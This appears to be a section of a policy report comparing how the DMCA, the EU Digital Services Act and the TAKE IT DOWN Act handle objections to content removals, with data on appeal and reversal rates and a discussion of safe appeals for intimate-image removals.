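The wait of 10 to 14 business days before the video returns gives a genuine copyright owner time to sue. Someone who sends false reports is unlikely to sue, and may be unable to, because the owner of an American work has to register it before suing. Sending a notice requires no registration. In such cases the video stays offline during the wait even though this protects nobody.

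Some uploaders never learn that they could object. If a service removes material because it noticed an apparent infringement itself, it doesn't have to tell the uploader. The duty to notify also applies only to material that a service stores for its users, so Google doesn't have to tell a newspaper that it has dropped an article from its search results. Most of the known false reports against journalists concerned search results.

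### Complaints and outside disputes in Europe

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host that restricts content must give the uploader specific reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The host does not have to do this if it has no contact details for the uploader or if the material is deceptive bulk advertising.

The uploader then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must answer in a "timely" manner, but the DSA sets no number of days. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and software may not make it alone. A compliance agent could therefore sort complaints and draft answers, but not decide complaints by itself.

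It is unclear how closely the staff must look at each appeal. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If a person spent five minutes on each appeal, the platforms would need about 4,300 full-time reviewers in total. At 30 seconds each, they would need about 430, but those reviewers could do little more than approve what the software suggested.

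The uploader can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The uploader pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Unlike the dispute body in the laboratory game, it can't force the platform to comply. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher interviewed in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, describes such bodies' decisions as advisory.

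The DSA also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. The platform must consider both the number of unfounded notices and their share of the sender's total, so it can treat a studio with 100 bad notices in a million differently from a person with nine in ten. It must also consider how serious the misuse was and, if possible, what the sender intended. As with limits on volume, a sender could evade the rule by changing names.

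Most small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints, outside dispute settlement and suspensions. These rules apply only to online platforms, so they may not help a publisher whose article has disappeared from a search engine.

### Hours to remove, weeks to restore

A platform can restore an image it removed under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it has little reason to. The Act protects platforms from liability for good-faith removals but not for restorations. A platform risks a penalty if an uploader's lie persuades it to restore an image, but it usually risks nothing by ignoring a truthful objection.

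| | DMCA | DSA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act on a request | "Expeditiously" | "Timely" | 48 hours |
| Must the service tell the uploader? | Yes, if it hosts the material and acted on a notice | Yes, with reasons | No |
| Who judges the objection? | Nobody, unless the complainant sues | Platform staff, then an outside body | No procedure |
| Time to restoration | 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice | No fixed limit for the platform; 90 to 180 days for the outside body's decision | No procedure |
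| Can the requester contest a refusal? | In court, or before a small-claims board if the other side agrees | Yes, by the same complaint and outside review | By complaining to the FTC |

Suppose a host removes a news video on Monday after a false copyright notice, and the publisher sends a valid counter-notice on Tuesday. The video returns 15 to 21 days after its removal. If online information reaches most of its audience in about 30 hours, even the shortest removal lasts 12 times that long.

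Publicity can get material restored faster than the legal procedure can, as it did for Press Gazette. A service that concludes a notice was invalid can restore the material early, but it risks losing its safe harbour if it is wrong.

### Why so few people object

Fiala and Husovec report that uploaders often send counter-notices for less than 1% of removed material. They argue that a lack of interest can't explain this, because the share of faulty notices is clearly higher. They are probably right, but the gap between faulty notices and counter-notices is smaller than it looks. Many of the questionable requests in the Berkeley sample gave vague addresses for material that may well have been pirated, and people who upload pirated material have little reason to object to its removal.

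Objecting can also be expensive. If the service restores the material and a court then finds that it infringes, the uploader may owe damages. An uploader who knowingly files a false counter-notice may also owe the other side's legal fees. Even an uploader who is almost certainly right may decide that objecting isn't worth the risk. If objecting raised the chance of a $10,000 judgment by one percentage point, it would cost $100 on average, which is more than most home videos earn.

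Some uploaders face risks besides the cost when they challenge a removal. The complainant receives their name and address, and uploaders outside the United States must agree that they can be sued in any federal district where the service can be found. A reporter at Monitori, the Georgian news outlet, could therefore have to defend a lawsuit on another continent. Fiala and Husovec also mention intimidation, poor prospects of success and the fact that some uploaders never hear about the removal.

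People in the EU can complain without giving the other side their address or accepting a foreign court's jurisdiction. The 165 million appeals suggest that many more people object when it is easy and safe. But platforms make almost all of their decisions under their own terms of service, so most of these appeals probably didn't involve legal removal requests.

### What reversal rates measure

The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the appealed decisions, or almost 50 million. The error rate across all their decisions could be different, because people may be more likely to appeal wrong decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of the uploaders of the wrongly removed posts appeal but only 5% of the others do, the platform receives 65 appeals. If it judges them all correctly, it reverses 20 removals and leaves the other 80 wrongful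 ones in place. It has then reversed 31% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all its removals were wrong.

Figures from out-of-court dispute bodies need even more careful reading. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers six platforms, including Facebook and TikTok. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares five bodies. Eder, Russo and their colleagues work either for one of those five, User Rights in Berlin, or for a company that sells moderation software.

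| Body and period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Several bodies, January to June 2025 (European Commission) | over 1,800 disputes reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026: all decisions | about 10,300 | 88% |
| Only decisions where it saw the content | about 2,900 | 59% |
| – platform had removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| – platform had left content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
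| – platform had suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User Rights, 2025: all concluded cases | Not given | 84.4% |
| Only cases with a full legal review | Not given | 72.1% |

The 88% figure is so high because 72% of the Appeals Centre's decisions were defaults. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can decide for the user without judging the merits. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. The 59% figure is therefore a better guide to the quality of platforms' decisions, though it covers only cases where a user complained and the reviewers could see the content.

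The Appeals Centre also judges content by the platform's own rules, and it doesn't accept disputes about copyright or illegal content. Its figures are therefore at best indirect evidence about legal requests. Its cases are also skewed toward Facebook and Instagram, which Courthouse News attributes partly to Meta making the appeal route easier to find.

Winning a challenge often doesn't change the outcome. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and less than 7% of Meta cases. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to decide and still doesn't receive consistent information about what platforms do afterwards. In *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the law firm RPC describes the European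 Commission's preliminary findings on reporting and appeals, and warns that shortfalls could lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reported that YouTube had sent the Appeals Centre no content, so the body had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube has since begun to share content. At User Rights, platforms conceded at the start of the procedure in 35.8% of completed cases. Some of these cases presumably involved mistakes that were obvious on review, but a platform may also concede because contesting the case would cost more.

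Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content in dispute. A compliance agent could prevent this by keeping the content with its record of the decision, where the law allows, for at least the six months in which the uploader can complain.

### When the service refuses to remove something

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that people can also contest a platform's decision to reject their notice of illegal content. The platform must acknowledge the notice, tell the sender its decision and explain how to challenge it.

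HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) measures how often reports and appeals get posts removed. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 posts on five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Its lawyers had judged each one very likely to be illegal. The platforms removed fewer than half after the first report. When HateAid complained about refusals, it succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. When it took cases to an outside body, 34% led to removal. After every available step, 57% of the posts were gone.

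Facebook and Instagram answered complaints much faster in 2025 than in 2024, but rejected nearly all of them. Speed is therefore a poor measure of appeals, as it is of removals. HateAid warns that its sample isn't representative, and as far as its report shows, no court had ruled on most of the posts. The sample is still useful evidence of under-removal because lawyers had checked every post.

The Appeals Centre's 63% reversal rate for refusals seems to support HateAid's complaint, but that rate also has a selection problem. About two-thirds of those cases concerned hate speech, and three campaigning organisations sent more than 1,000 of them. People who report hate speech professionally probably choose stronger cases than ordinary users do.

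Ordinary users may never reach the appeal. HateAid found that reporting a threat as a breach of Facebook's rules took five clicks, while reporting it as illegal took at least 15. Someone who takes the shorter route may lose the DSA's guarantees without realising it. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 Americans to report posts on simulated platforms. Participants wanted to learn the outcome promptly and to be protected against people who report acceptable posts, so the interests of requesters and uploaders overlap here.

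Outside review is too slow for the most urgent refusals, such as a platform's wrongful refusal to remove an intimate image. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, removing content after more than 46 days made almost no difference to people's feeds, and a decision after 65 days would come later than that. A service should send such refusals to a second reviewer within hours.

### What an automated decision must disclose

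The DSA requires the service to tell the uploader what it restricted, where and for how long. The service must also give the facts behind the decision, the legal ground or house rule, and the ways to object. It must disclose whether software found the material and whether software helped make the decision. If the service used automation, it must also tell the person who sent the request.

A statement can cover all of these points and still be useless. Suppose a musician learns only that automated tools removed her video for copyright infringement. She can't tell whether the software mistook her recording for someone else's, or recognised the song correctly but didn't know about her licence. She could answer a more specific statement:

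- seconds 42 to 70 of the video match a named recording, which a named company says it owns;
- the software found no licence and didn't consider fair use;
- no person has reviewed the decision;
- a copy of a licence, or proof that the recording is hers, could change the result.

A confidence score of 0.83 would help her much less, because she couldn't tell from it which fact to dispute. If the service removed the video only because time ran out, it should say so in the statement. Otherwise she may waste her one objection disputing a judgement that nobody made.

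An uploader who learns exactly how a program recognised an unlawful image could alter the next copy to avoid a match. The service can explain what the image matched without revealing how close the match was or which features produced it.

Platforms don't always disclose basic facts about how they decide cases. HateAid suspects that TikTok and X decide many cases automatically without labelling them. X answered 88% of its complaints in under an hour. This doesn't prove that software made the decisions, since a person could read a short post in that time, but outsiders have no way to check.

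### Objections to the removal of intimate images

An uploader's right to object would help an adult performer who loses her own pictures because a stranger claimed to be her. But copying the DMCA's procedure would endanger genuine victims. A former partner could sign a counter-notice, and the woman in the picture would have about two weeks to sue him in federal court. If she couldn't afford to, or didn't want her name in public court records, the service would restore the picture. He could also pressure her by threatening to object.

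These dangers come from automatic restoration and from making the parties deal with each other, but an appeal can work without either. The DSA doesn't require platforms to restore material while they consider a complaint, and it allows them to reveal who sent the request only if that is strictly necessary.

An American platform could voluntarily offer something similar. The uploader would write only to the platform and choose from a few grounds, such as being the person shown or having a signed release. The picture would stay down during the review. Staff would never forward the uploader's message to the person who reported the picture, since it might contain a threat. If they needed a fact from her, they would ask one specific question, through a helpline if she preferred.

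Keeping her name from him does little if he already knows who she is, but withholding other details of the request can still protect her new telephone number or the friend who sent the request for her.

Even a private review can do more harm than good if the reviewers are careless. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 images, 950 of them rightly. If uploaders object to 10% of those 950 removals and reviewers wrongly accept 2% of the objections, about two harmful images return. Suppose uploaders also object to half of the 50 wrongful removals, and reviewers restore 20 lawful images. If one harmful image online is as bad as 20 wrongful removals, the two mistakes outweigh the 20 corrections. The appeal would be worthwhile only if reviewers accepted no more than about 1% of the false objections.

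The platform should therefore restore an image only on strong evidence, not because one account seems slightly more plausible. A performer may be able to provide such evidence by showing her face on a live video call for comparison with the picture. This reduces her privacy somewhat, but unlike an identity check on everyone who asks for a removal, it affects only people who choose to object.
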